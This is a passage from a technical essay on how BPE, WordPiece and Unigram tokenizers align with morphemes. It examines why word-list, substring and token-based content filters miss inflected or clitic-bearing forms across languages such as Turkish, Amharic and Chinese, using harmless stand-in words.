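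The stem is just as unstable as the suffix. Suppose "new" is the harmless stand-in for a blocked word, and a program looks for it among the tokens. After eight merges, the unseen word "newer" becomes "new", "e", "r" and "·", so the program finds "new" there, but it doesn't find it in "newest". A ninth merge would join "low" to the end symbol, and even the word "low" would be a different token from the "low" in "lowest".

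BPE does not favour morphemes at the outset. If the training data also contained "newer" twice, the pair w+e would occur 10 times and would merge first. The resulting symbol "we" joins the last letter of the stem to the first letter of the suffix in both "lower" and "newest". "Lowest" would then contain "we" followed by "s", so the tokenizer could never form "est" within it. In the original example, BPE merged the suffix "est" into one symbol because it happened to be frequent.

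Sennrich and colleagues considered programs that search for morphemes or split compounds, but found that these reduced vocabulary size only moderately and still left some words unknown, which was the problem they wanted to solve. BPE can always split a word into single letters if necessary. Many current tokenizers start from bytes instead of letters, which covers every character of every script.

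### WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by merging. *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenization, traces it to work on Japanese and Korean from 2012 and notes its use in BERT, an influential language model from 2018. The difference from BPE lies in how it chooses a pair. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) gives the score of a pair as

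P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)),

the probability of the pair divided by the probabilities of its two parts. A high score means that the parts occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. WordPiece also treats a letter at the start of a word as a different symbol from the same letter inside one, as *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) explains.

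Using counts instead of probabilities leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Across the four training words, non-initial "e" occurs 17 times and non-initial "s" 9 times, so e+s scores 9 / (17 × 9), or about 0.06. An initial "w" and the "i" after it occur 3 times each, always together, so w+i scores 3 / (3 × 3), or about 0.33. WordPiece would therefore begin inside the stem of "widest", with w+i or with i+d, which has the same score, whereas BPE began with part of the suffix -est.

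This rule should give a common suffix a low score with any one stem, because the suffix follows many different stems. But the rule governs only which strings enter the vocabulary, so it doesn't guarantee that a word will be divided between stem and suffix. To divide a word, WordPiece takes the longest entry that matches the beginning of the word, then the longest that matches the beginning of the remainder, and so on. If the vocabulary contains "cat", "cats", "suit", "u" and "it", "catsuit" becomes "cats", "u" and "it", because the program never reconsiders its first choice. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020) defines the procedure so that the whole word becomes a single "unknown" token if no entry matches at some point.

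The third common method, Unigram, works in the opposite direction, starting with a large set of candidate strings and removing some of them. *Subword Regularization* (2018), which introduced the method, assigns every token a probability and calculates the probability of a division as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The algorithm estimates how much less probable the training text would become without each token, discards the tokens whose removal would reduce that probability least, and repeats this until the vocabulary has the intended size. It always keeps single characters. Because every division has a probability, the method can supply several token sequences for one string, though a tokenizer normally uses the most probable one.

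With invented probabilities of 0.02 for "low" and 0.03 for "est", the division into the two has a probability of 0.0006. If "lowest" is also in the vocabulary with a probability of 0.0004, the tokenizer separates the suffix. If "lowest" has a probability of 0.001, the word stays whole. Unigram therefore fuses a stem and a suffix under the condition

p(lowest) > p(low) × p(est).

A tokenizer that considers the whole word before choosing how to divide it can avoid the mistake in "catsuit". But it would still divide a frequent word differently from a rare word with the same ending.

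### Scoring a division

Boundary precision is the share of a tokenizer's cuts that fall on a morpheme boundary, recall is the share of morpheme boundaries that it cuts, and F1 combines the two. In an invented example, a tokenizer divides "kitaplarımızda" ("in our books") into kita, pları, mız and da, cutting after letters 4, 9 and 12. The inner morpheme boundaries come after letters 5, 8 and 12, so only the last cut is right. Precision, recall and F1 are all one third, even though the number of tokens is correct and the other two cuts are each only one letter off.

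Studies differ in what they count. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* includes the end of the word as a boundary, which every tokenizer gets right. The effect on this one word is large:

| Division | F1, inner boundaries only | F1, word end included |
|---|---|---|
| kitap + lar + ımız + da | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| kita + pları + mız + da | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| One token per letter | 0.38 | 0.44 |
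| One token for the whole word | 0.00 | 0.40 |

If only inner boundaries count, cutting the word into single letters gives a higher F1 than the invented division, because it finds all three boundaries and the ten extra cuts don't lower the score enough to offset this. A middling score is therefore weak evidence that a tokenizer has found anything like morphemes.

A filter that looks up stems may miss a word even when the tokenizer cuts at every morpheme boundary. Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, give the example of "books" split into "boo", "k" and "s". One of the two cuts falls at the only morpheme boundary, before the "s", so boundary recall is 1 and precision is 1/2. But the stem "book" is not a token. If the score instead counts whole tokens that match a morpheme, only "s" qualifies, so precision falls to 1/3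 and recall to 1/2.

### Measured alignment

*Morpheus* compared seven ways of dividing about 30,000 inflected Turkish words. It scored them with MorphScore, a test that Arnett and colleagues developed from grammatically annotated texts, and averaged the F1 of each word over all words. The three standard algorithms scored almost the same, with 0.35 for ordinary BPE, 0.35 for WordPiece and 0.36 for Unigram. Byte-level BPE scored 0.44, partly because it made more cuts, some of which were bound to be right. It cut almost every word, while the other three left about a quarter of them whole. It found 54% of the boundaries, but only 37% of its cuts were correct.

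*Morpheus* is named after its new tokenizer, which scored 0.61. The tokenizer uses a small neural network to estimate the probability of a morpheme boundary between each pair of neighbouring letters. The network learned from the output of Morfessor, an older program that searches for morphemes without human labels and scored 0.55. For example, the new tokenizer correctly divided "köpeğim" ("my dog") into the stem köpeğ and the ending -im, while both kinds of BPE produced "köp" and "eğim". The correct division of "saatlerde" ("at the hours") is saat, ler and de. Byte-level BPE found only the first boundary ("saat" and "lerde"), the new tokenizer found only the second ("saatler" and "de"), and ordinary BPE left the word whole.

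"Köpeğim" also contains a problem that no choice of boundaries can solve. The last consonant of "köpek", the Turkish for "dog", changes before a vowel, so a filter with "köpek" on its list wouldn't find it in "köpeğ". One rule-based tokenizer in the comparison restored "köpek" and had the highest MorphScore, 0.65. But it also rewrote the ending, so its tokens spelled "köpeküm", which isn't a word. That would be acceptable for a filter that only reads text, but not for a model that has to write it.

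The new tokenizer aligned better but needed 30% more tokens than byte-level BPE for the same text. In a test with small language models trained on equal amounts of computation, it also led to slightly worse predictions, at 1.451 bits per character against 1.411. This gap may not be due to the units themselves, because the longer token sequences meant that its model was trained on about a quarter less text, and there was only one training run per tokenizer.

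MorphScore is a coarse measure for Turkish. Arnett and colleagues find the stem of a word by comparing it with its dictionary form, as "launched" with "launch", and treat everything before the stem as one prefix and everything after it as one suffix. "Kitaplarımızda" therefore has a single boundary, after "kitap", and a tokenizer that produced "kitap" and "larımızda" would get a perfect score. *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (2026), a study of Irish, cites criticism of MorphScore for omitting boundaries between suffixes, because they are so common in Turkish. The new tokenizer's 0.61 probably reflects how well it finds stems more than how well it separates endings. Finding stems is also more useful than separating endings for a filter with a list of stems.

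How words that a tokenizer leaves whole are treated matters even more. Land and Meister used MorphScore to score a BPE tokenizer on English words. It scored 0.11 when they excluded words that became a single token and 0.19 when they counted those words as correct. The second score rose to 0.70 when they put a space before each word, as in running text, because many more words then became single tokens. The vocabulary was the same in all three cases. A whole-word token preserves the word but hides the stem from a program that searches for the stem's token, so whether it counts as a success depends on the purpose.

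Arnett and colleagues applied MorphScore to five widely used tokenizers in 70 languages. Average precision ranged from 0.11 to 0.23, meaning that most cuts inside words were in the wrong place. Average recall ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. The Llama 2 tokenizer had the highest recall, which the researchers attribute to it cutting words into too many pieces. The sample favoured the tokenizers because it included only words spelled as a stem with something added before or after it, which left out irregular forms such as the English "is".

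These results support premise 2. Tokens sometimes match morphemes, and more often than random cuts would, but a stem doesn't reliably have the same token in all its forms. The scores don't show how much this matters. Arnett and colleagues tested that separately by comparing alignment with the published results of language models on seven tasks, including drawing inferences, classifying texts by topic and choosing the verb form that agrees with a subject. Alignment measured by recall explained 2.4% of the variation in performance, and alignment measured by precision explained 0.5%. Better-aligned tokenizers were associated with slightly worse results.

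This is evidence against simply inferring bad performance from bad token boundaries, and premise 4 depends on something like that inference for learned filters. But none of the models was a filter, and Arnett and colleagues analysed the tasks together, so there is no separate figure for classification. The languages compared also differ in far more than their tokenization, although the analysis accounted for each model's size and each language's share of its training data. Arnett and colleagues themselves say the results are not conclusive.

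Comparisons between groups of languages have been fragile before. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024) introduced MorphScore with 22 languages. Half were agglutinative languages like Turkish, which string together endings with one meaning each, and half were fusional languages, whose endings often combine several meanings. On average, tokens matched morphemes better in the agglutinative group. But *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) points out that English, which counted as fusional, had the second-highest score and that five fusional languages scored above Turkish. The link between morpheme alignment and performance may be stronger within a single language. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) compared tokenizers for Telugu, a language of southern India. Antall and Saha (2026) summarise its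 finding in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* as a moderate correlation between the two.

The relationship may be weak because morphemes are not the best units for predicting text. Vemula and Krishnamurthy examined models that learn to divide words as they learn to predict them, instead of using a fixed tokenizer. In English, such a model moved from "rea" and "ping" to the correct "reap" and "ing" early in training. In Tamil, it divided one word correctly after 450 training steps but had switched to a wrong division by step 7,150. Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, trained two models of the same general kind on English. Their units were short and matched morpheme boundaries only to a limited degree, yet the better model beat a comparable one with a fixed tokenizer by about 3 points on a set of language tests. Both studies used small models. Still, if models that learn their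 own units move away from morphemes, poor alignment is not necessarily a defect for predicting text, although it can still matter for a filter that looks up stems.

### Amharic roots

All the scores above depend on the assumption that a word is a row of morphemes that a tokenizer could in principle cut between. English has exceptions, such as "foot" and "feet", where a vowel change inside the word marks the plural. Amharic, a Semitic language of Ethiopia, regularly forms words by changing the vowels inside them. A root consists of consonants, usually three, and the vowels between them carry grammatical information. Antall and Saha use the root s-b-r, which has to do with breaking and appears in "säbbärä" ("he broke") and "säbari" ("breaker").

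In a Latin transcription, the consonants are at least visible as separate letters. The Amharic script combines each consonant with its vowel in one character:

| Word | Meaning | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| ሰበረ | he broke | ሰ (sä) + በ (bä) + ረ (rä) |
| ሰባሪ | breaker | ሰ (sä) + ባ (ba) + ሪ (ri) |

The two words share only their first character. The second character stands for "b" in both, but በ and ባ are as distinct to a computer as "b" and "c", so no string of characters spells the root s-b-r in both words. Antall and Saha prove more generally that if even one consonant of a root has a different vowel in two words, no token made of whole characters can represent the root in both. If all the vowels differ, the two words share no characters from the root. A larger vocabulary can't help, because the string the tokenizer would need does not exist in the text.

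A substring rule fails for the same reason. If its list included "he broke", it would catch "ተሰበረ" ("it was broken"), which adds one character at the front, but miss "breaker". Splitting characters into bytes doesn't solve the problem either. በ and ባ each take up three bytes and share the first two, but those two bytes don't identify the consonant, because 64 code points share them, enough for eight consonants. The third byte depends on both the consonant and the vowel.

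Other Semitic languages have a milder version of the problem. Arabic writes most short vowels as optional marks or not at all, so "kataba" ("he wrote") is normally written with just the letters k-t-b. "Kātib" ("writer") has an extra letter for the long vowel after the k, so the two words share only the string t-b. Arnett and colleagues found too few suitable words in Amharic, Arabic or Hebrew to include them, so their figures for 70 languages exclude the languages in which substrings work worst.

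A program can still recover the Amharic consonants, because Unicode, the standard that numbers characters for computers, assigns eight consecutive numbers to each of them. Counting from the start of the script's block, በ is number 96 and ባ is number 99. Dividing by 8 gives 12 for both, which identifies the consonant, and the remainders of 0 and 3 identify the vowels. Antall and Saha used this arithmetic to build a tokenizer that gives each root its own token, and tested it against controls with scrambled roots. But the arithmetic can't determine which of a word's consonants belong to the root. The Amharic word for "it was broken" has the consonants t-s-b-r, and identifying the "t" as a prefix requires a grammar or a list of roots.

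## What the comparison between clitics and tokens supports

A filter that looks for the whole word "cat" misses it in "the cat's tail", and one that looks for the token "cat" misses it when the tokenizer cuts "cats" into "c" and "ats". Both filters match units that don't line up with morphemes, so a small change next to the stem can affect whether they detect it.

That resemblance doesn't by itself justify carrying conclusions from one case to the other. Norton (2011), in *Analogy*, argues that an inference by analogy is only as good as the fact that supports it, using cases such as Galileo's observations of the moon. Galileo saw shadows there like those of mountains on Earth and correctly inferred that the moon has mountains. The inference was sound because light travels in straight lines in both places, so a shadow of that shape needs something tall to cast it. The moon's hollows also looked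 like seas, but no comparable fact connects a hollow with water, and the moon has no seas.

A filter that checks units one at a time finds a stem only when the stem is a unit by itself. This is true whether the units are words or tokens, so a blocklist of tokens should have the same problem that clitics cause for a word list. A learned classifier weighs all the tokens together, so applying the same conclusion to it would need some other support.

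### Differences that matter for a filter

Speakers place clitics by rules of grammar. In Serbo-Croatian, the clitics "smo" ("we"), "mu" ("to him") and "je" ("her") must come in second position. They follow "zašto" ("why") in "Zašto smo mu je predstavili juče?" ("Why did we introduce her to him yesterday?"), and they follow the verb when it starts the sentence. Speakers don't need the concept of a clitic to place them correctly. In *Types of clitics in the world's languages*, Haspelmath suggests that "word" and "clitic" may be tools for linguists that play no role in speakers' mental grammars.

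No rule of English predicts where a tokenizer will cut. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples from GPT-4o, whose tokenizer keeps "glass" whole but cuts "glitter" into "gl" and "itter" and "glisten" into "g" and "listen". English speakers associate "gl" with shining, but of the three words only "glitter" has it as a token. An engineer can find the cuts by running the tokenizer, which is much easier than describing the grammar of a language such as Serbo-Croatian.

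Frequency and meaning are related, however. Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, found that standard tokens capture much of the information that a word's form carries about its meaning, including some that morphemes miss. GPT-4's tokens were uninformative outside the Latin alphabet, but GPT-4o's were better. Some tokens also coincide with chunks that readers use. Haslett, Chan and Hsiao (2025), in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, found that people recognise a word faster after reading another that ends in the same token, as the French words "aspirine" and "morphine" do. Shared strings of letters that are not tokens explain far less of this effect.

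A clitic usually leaves its host recognisable. "Cat's" still contains the letters of "cat", for example, although a vowel changes in some Polish verbs. A substring rule can therefore handle most clitics, though it also flags "concatenate". A search through tokens is less reliable because a shifted boundary can replace every token of the stem. *SuTRA* (Rathore, Gole and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary BPE cuts the Hindi "asādhāran" into "asā" and "dhāran". The negative prefix is only "a", so the first token combines the prefix with the start of the stem "sādhāran", and the second contains only the rest of the stem.

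Rathore and colleagues also measured how often small changes, such as a typo or a different suffix, alter the tokens that cover a word's root, using 10,000 words in each of three Indian languages. Lower scores are better. BPE scored 0.23 in Hindi, 0.30 in Gujarati and 0.32 in Marathi, while their own tokenizer, which penalises merges across morpheme boundaries, scored close to zero. The test combines typos with suffixes, so it doesn't isolate grammar. A tokenizer can also score low without matching morpheme boundaries. If every letter were a token, for example, a new suffix wouldn't alter the tokens of an unchanged root. An older tokenizer in the comparison scored between 0.05 and 0.07, but it produced about three tokens per morpheme and matched few of the boundaries.

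Anyone who knows the language can read a sentence that the filter missed and notice that a clitic is attached to the listed word. They can't find a bad token boundary this way, because token boundaries aren't visible in the text.

### Two imagined filters

Suppose two filters share a list of every stem the operator wants to block, including "cat" and "feline". One filter has no grammar and compares each string between spaces with the list. The other has a complete grammar of English and can work out any word's stem from its morphemes, but it receives the text as numbered tokens from an arbitrary tokenizer. It can interpret only tokens that spell exactly one morpheme.

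| Text | Word list without grammar | Grammar behind a tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| "cats", cut into cat + s | passes | flags |
| "cats", cut into c + ats | passes | passes |
| "cats", as one token | passes | passes |
| "cat", cut into c + at | flags | passes |
| "feline", as one token | flags | flags |
| "the animal that purrs" | passes | passes |

The word list fails whenever anything attaches to "cat", regardless of the tokenizer. The filter with the grammar handles the plural only if the tokenizer splits it in the right place, and it can miss the bare word "cat", which the word list catches. Its results would change from one tokenizer to another, and tokenizers differ a lot. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports between 4 and 9 tokens for "antidisestablishmentarianism".

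If the second filter can spell out its tokens, it can join "C" and "ats" into "cats", apply its grammar and flag everything in the table except "the animal that purrs". The badly placed token boundaries caused errors only because the filter had no access to the letters. Haslett, Chan and Hsiao make a similar distinction for language models. Tokenization is a lossless encoding of the text, but a model has no direct access to the letters inside a token. A programmer can avoid the problem by running a morpheme-aware filter on the text before it is tokenized.

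Real language models fall between these two versions of the second filter, since they learn a good deal about the spelling of their tokens. Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, shows how incomplete that knowledge can be. Chinese characters contain components called radicals, which often hint at the meaning. Characters with the same radical often begin with the same bytes. Haslett asked GPT-4 whether pairs of characters shared a radical. When they did, the average probability of a correct "yes" was 99% for characters that the tokenizer had split into three single bytes and 22% for characters that were one token each. The two groups contained different characters, so tokenization may not account for the whole gap. The result corresponds to the third row of the table, where a token that covers the whole word hides its parts.

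### Whether the analogy explains anything about neural models

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that the analogy only illustrates a familiar point, that a rule or reference that relies on units can fail when their boundaries move. A page reference can fail in a new edition for the same reason, but that does not help explain a neural network.

The sceptic is right that language models do not look up tokens in a list. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes how they assemble a representation of a word from several tokens, and Busigin and Pinter (2026) trace the steps in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took English words that are normally one token in the model Llama 2, split each into two, and compared the model's internal state late in processing with its state for the whole word. Most of the recovery of the whole-word state began in the model's second layer. Attention,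 the component that moves information between tokens, carried a signal from the first piece to the last, and the next component combined that signal with the last piece. Twelve models showed the same two stages.

The repair sometimes fails, in at least one case where a linguist would not expect it to. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model continued almost as it would after the whole word, with predictions such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", which is much closer to its morphemes, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word such as "draft" or "diet". An analogy that leads us to expect harm from cuts inside a stem is therefore wrong in this case.

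The best defence of the analogy is that it suggests something specific to measure, namely whether models treat tokens as if they were morphemes. Haslett tested this by asking models which of five words was unlike the others. In one French example, all five words ended in the suffix "-ons", but the last token of "entrons" was "rons" instead of "ons". Across 12 European languages, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the word with the mismatched token 34% of the time. When its last token matched the others, they picked it 20% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. They picked a word with a different suffix over 90% of the time, so a misleading token had at most a fifth of the effect of a different suffix. Llama 3 showed a smaller effect of a misleading token, at 26% against 20%.

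The models mostly recognised the suffix despite the tokenizer's cut, but not completely. This suggests that the analogy has some relevance to neural models, though it supports only a modest effect. Haslett used isolated words and expects context to reduce the influence of misleading tokens. The models are also old.

An analogy can guide research even if it is wrong about the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes how nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for patterns like those of sound. Quantum theory later explained the light in an entirely different way, but the analogy had helped physicists decide what to look for. The comparison between clitics and tokens is useful in the same limited way, as a source of predictions to test.

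### Three predictions

**Word-list filters should fail most where many pieces attach to a stem.** Suppose a noun has several slots for attached pieces, and the i-th slot is filled in a share pᵢ of the noun's occurrences. If the slots are independent, a whole-word rule for the bare noun misses a share of

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If one slot is filled 30% of the time, the rule misses 30% of occurrences. With three such slots, filled independently, it misses 66%. Real slots are not independent, but an extra slot cannot reduce the number of misses.

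An operator could list every form instead. An English noun typically has four, as in "cat", "cats", "cat's" and "cats'". A Turkish noun can be singular or plural, with no possessor or one of six, and in any of six cases. That gives 2 × 7 × 6 = 84 combinations, though a few are spelled alike. A list with room for 10,000 entries, like the one AWS offers, would be full after about 120 Turkish nouns. The prediction concerns whole-word rules, and a substring rule should miss far fewer of these forms, except where the stem changes, as "köpek" ("dog") does in "köpeğim" ("my dog").

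**Learned classifiers should fail less, because they can recombine pieces.** *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found models trained to follow instructions surprisingly tolerant of non-canonical tokenizations. But *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes this tolerance as emerging only partially during training, and most of the early evidence came from English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three models on randomly chosen tokenizations of the same text, across six tasks and 27 languages. Average scores fell by 24% for Llama 3.1, 11% for Qwen3 and 10% for Gemma 3, with larger drops in languages whose words the tokenizer normally cuts into more pieces.

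Ordinary grammar should harm performance less than that. A plural such as "cats" reaches the model in its canonical tokenization, whereas Ghosh and Jyothi deliberately used sequences that models don't normally receive. Performance also fell less on their multiple-choice tasks, which are closer to a choice between "flag" and "pass", than on tasks with short written answers. Learned classifiers should therefore have a small miss rate, though a larger one in languages where words break into many tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi reduced the sensitivity in other languages by training a model on varied tokenizations of English alone, so part of any such gap may be fixable without using morphology.

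Recombination should work less well when the whole word is unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues gave five language models the questions from an earlier experiment, in which 60 Italian speakers chose which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real one. The models agreed with individual speakers between 49% and 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. FastText, an older model that represents a word by its overlapping strings of letters, agreed 66% of the time. The comparison favours fastText, because the original experiment used its similarity scores to choose the words. Even so, the result is a reason to expect more misses on rare derived words than on plurals of common nouns.

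**Morphological analysis should help with attached pieces but not with paraphrase or new vocabulary.** An analyser can find the listed stem in "cats", but not in "the animal that purrs" or an entirely new word for a cat, because neither contains it. A new word built on an old stem, such as "catless", is an intermediate case because the analyser can find the stem, but the filter still has to decide whether the word is harmful. If a morpheme-aware filter improved as much on paraphrases as on plurals and clitics, something other than its morphology would have to explain at least part of the improvement.

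## Filters that match listed words

Premises 3 and 4 are easiest to test with word lists, because anyone who knows the matching rule can work out by hand which texts a filter flags. Premise 3 needs little more support, since AWS and Discord offer word-list filters, and the makers of survey software, forum software and training data for language models use them too. Whether an attached ending changes the result, as premise 4 predicts, depends on where the filter allows a match to begin and end.

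### What counts as a boundary

Discord operators can add asterisks to a keyword as wildcards, which gives them four matching rules. The keyword "cat" matches only the whole word, "cat\*" matches words that begin with it, "\*cat" matches words that end with it, and "\*cat\*" matches words that contain it anywhere. For example, "\*cat" blocks "bobcat" and "copycat", while "cat\*" blocks "cats" and allows "concatenate" but also blocks "catalogue".

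Other filters use regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text. The symbol `\b` stands for a position with a word character (a letter, digit or underscore) on one side and none on the other. LimeSurvey's *Using regular expressions*, part of the manual for a survey program, explains that adding `\b` to a list entry for "hell" lets people write "hello".

Programs differ in which letters they treat as part of a word. In JavaScript, the language of most web pages, `\b` recognises only the unaccented letters a to z. If the listed word is "café", JavaScript finds no boundary between "é" and a following space, since neither is a word character, so the filter passes "the café opened". It finds a boundary between "é" and "s", so it flags the plural in "the cafés opened". *Censored pattern*, a thread on the support forum of the discussion software Discourse, includes a proposal to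 let operators set the boundaries for each entry, with `\b` for words that end in plain letters and more careful patterns for the rest.

The filter for C4, a collection of English web pages that Google engineers assembled to train language models, uses a third rule. In the code published with Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4*, a listed word counts only if neither the character before it nor the one after it is a letter from a to z.

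A fourth rule comes from Annex 29 of Unicode, the standard for encoding characters. The annex (Unicode Consortium, 2026) gives default rules for dividing text into words, which programs can use for selecting a word by double-clicking, moving the cursor and "whole word" searches. The rules allow a break before and after most punctuation, including hyphens, but not at an apostrophe between two letters, so they treat "can't" and "cat's" as single words.

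The four rules give these results for the entry "cat":

| Text | Whitespace on both sides | `\b` | C4 | Unicode default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| my cat slept | flags | flags | flags | flags |
| a cat-like walk | passes | flags | flags | flags |
| the cat's tail | passes | flags | flags | passes |
| my cats slept | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Two of the rules catch the clitic 's, and none catches the plural affix. The difference comes from spelling rather than the grammar of clitics, because English writers put an apostrophe before 's and those two rules treat an apostrophe as a boundary.

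### The limits of the Unicode rules

The Unicode Consortium writes that no uniform set of rules can resolve all issues across languages, or even all ambiguous cases within one language. It asks programmers to adapt its default rules where they can, and does not present them as a definition of the word.

The default rules are awkward to adapt to French. In "l'objectif" ("the objective"), an apostrophe joins the article to the noun, so a whole-word search for "objectif" fails under these rules. The Unicode Consortium suggests an extra rule for French and Italian that allows a break between an apostrophe and a vowel. That rule separates "objectif" from its article. It leaves "aujourd'hui" ("today") whole because "h" is not a vowel, but for the same reason it fails to separate "homme" ("man") in "l'homme". Adding "h" to the vowels would separate "homme" but also split "aujourd'hui".

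Korean writers attach the ending 에 ("in") to the noun before it, much as Turkish writers attach -da, but Korean standards count such endings as separate words. The Unicode Consortium counts five words in the Korean for "I live in Chicago", although spaces divide it into only three pieces. The default rules find a boundary only at a space or punctuation, so a whole-word search for a Korean noun misses it whenever an ending follows. If the noun is in Latin letters, as "Chicago" may be, a program can separate the ending by cutting where the script changes, but otherwise it needs a dictionary.

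### The Turkish entry "kitap"

Suppose an operator blocks the Turkish word "kitap" ("book"), again as a harmless stand-in. Substring matching finds "kitaplarımızda" ("in our books"), but whole-word matching misses it under all four rules because a letter follows the "p".

Neither method finds "kitabı", which means "his or her book" or, as the object of a verb, "the book". Turkish changes the final "p" of "kitap" to "b" before an ending that starts with a vowel, so "kitabı" doesn't contain the string "kitap".

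These examples divide premise 4 into two parts. A whole-word filter is not invariant to any ending that adds letters directly to the stem. A substring filter is invariant to all such endings unless the stem's spelling changes, because adding letters before or after a string leaves the string itself intact.

How often that happens depends on the language. Turkish "kitap" and Kiswahili "kitabu" both come from the Arabic "kitāb". Kiswahili speakers treat the first syllable of "kitabu" as a singular prefix and replace it in the plural. The table compares these words with two from Tamil and Quechua.

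| Language and listed word | Text | Whole word | Substring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish kitap, "book" | kitaplarımızda, "in our books" | passes | flags |
| Turkish kitap | kitabı, "his or her book" | passes | passes |
| Arabic كتاب (kitāb), "book" | والكتاب (wa-l-kitāb), "and the book" | passes | flags |
| Arabic كتاب | كتب (kutub), "books" | passes | passes |
| Kiswahili kitabu, "book" | vitabu, "books" | passes | passes |
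| Tamil புத்தகம் (puttakam), "book" | புத்தகமும் (puttakamum), "the book too" | passes | passes |
| Quechua wasi, "house" | wasikunapipas, "in the houses too" | passes | flags |

The Tamil clitic -um means much the same as the Turkish "da". In Latin transcription, it leaves the noun intact. In Tamil script, the listed word ends in the letter for "m" with a dot that marks the absence of a vowel, and the clitic replaces the dot with a sign for "u". The listed string therefore no longer appears in the text, although the noun sounds the same.

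Wildcards would solve most of the Turkish problem. The entries "kitap\*" and "kitab\*" together cover every form of the noun with an ending. However, only someone who knows Turkish would think to add the second entry, which also blocks "kitabe" ("inscription"). In Arabic, a wildcard at the end of an entry does not match "and the book", because the conjunction and the article come before the noun.

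Clitics also cause a kind of miss that affects only multi-word entries. Serbo-Croatian clitics go in second position, which can be inside a phrase. "Taj čovek" means "that man", but "that man loved Marija" can be "taj je čovek voleo Mariju", with the auxiliary "je" between the two words. An exact filter for "taj čovek" misses this sentence whether it looks for whole words or substrings, even though both words are in their listed form with spaces around them.

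### Listing every form

An operator could keep whole-word matching and list each form of the noun. Suppose a stem has several slots for attached pieces, and the i-th slot either stays empty or holds one of mᵢ pieces. The stem then has up to

(1 + m₁)(1 + m₂)…(1 + mₙ)

forms. With four slots that can hold 3, 4, 5 and 10 different pieces, the number is 4 × 5 × 6 × 11 = 1,320. This is an illustration and doesn't describe any particular language. The 84 combinations for a Turkish noun come from the same formula. It gives a maximum because some pieces may exclude each other and some forms may look the same.

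Even 84 is too low for Turkish, because speakers can add another set of plural and case endings after the ending -ki. For example, -ki turns "kitapta" ("in the book") into "kitaptaki" ("the one in the book"), which can then become "kitaptakilerde" ("in the ones in the book").

Discord allows three custom keyword filters with up to 1,000 entries each, so two stems with 1,320 forms each would take up 2,640 of the 3,000 available entries.

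The practical problem is smaller than the number of forms suggests, because most forms are rare. Suppose the four slots in the illustration are full in 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the stem's occurrences, independently. The bare stem then makes up 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 of all occurrences, or about 48%, although it is only one of 1,320 forms. Adding the three forms in which only the first slot is full raises the share to 68%. A short list of common forms could therefore prevent most unintended misses, but it would be much less effective against someone looking for an unlisted form.

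A program could avoid lengthening the list by reducing each word of the text to its dictionary form, a step called lemmatisation, and looking that up.

### The Scunthorpe problem

Substring matching makes most of those entries unnecessary but causes false alarms. Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscene word. In April 1996, a profanity filter at the internet provider AOL prevented people in Scunthorpe from creating accounts. In 2020, Twitter's filter made the same kind of mistake with Dominic Cummings's surname.

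The risk of an accidental match falls quickly as entries get longer. If letters occurred at random, a given three-letter string would start at one position in 26³, or 17,576, and a given five-letter string at one in about 11.9 million. Letters don't occur at random, and a long entry can still appear in a harmless related word. But the calculation gives a reason to treat short and long entries differently, since a substring rule will often match by accident for "cat" but rarely for "kitap".

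Operators usually deal with false alarms by adding exceptions. Discord's keyword rules accept an allow list of up to 100 words or phrases. *Dataset Card for filtered-mc4* includes an example by hiroshi-matsuda-rit of a filter for Japanese web pages with a similar exception. Its pattern matches the Japanese word for "sex" anywhere in the text, except directly after the characters that would make it "unisex". Someone has to think of each exception, usually after the filter has blocked something harmless.

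### Languages without spaces

Chinese, Japanese and Thai writers don't put spaces between words, so a rule that requires a space on each side of a listed word would almost never find it. The Unicode rules avoid this by allowing a break around every Chinese character, but this makes a "whole word" search in Chinese the same as a substring search, with the same false alarms. For example, a search for 和服 ("kimono") finds a match in 产品和服务 ("products and services"), which consists of 产品 ("products"), 和 ("and") and 服务 ("services"). The match combines 和 with the first character of 服务.

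The Unicode Consortium says that finding words reliably in Thai, Lao, Chinese or Japanese requires a dictionary or a comparable method. NVIDIA's documentation for training-data filters, *stages.text.filters.heuristic_filter*, mentions external libraries that split Chinese and Japanese text. In a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's programmers track their work, a user pointed out that Chinese words seemed to be split into single characters in the word statistics for a bad-word detection system. A developer agreed to look into proper segmentation. A dictionary would prevent the mistake with "kimono", but it is unlikely to contain new slang.

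C4 contains almost no text in these languages, because its builders kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English. The filter code for mC4, its multilingual counterpart, searches for the listed strings anywhere in Chinese, Japanese and Thai text. In every other language, a listed word counts only if it has a non-word character or the edge of the text on each side.

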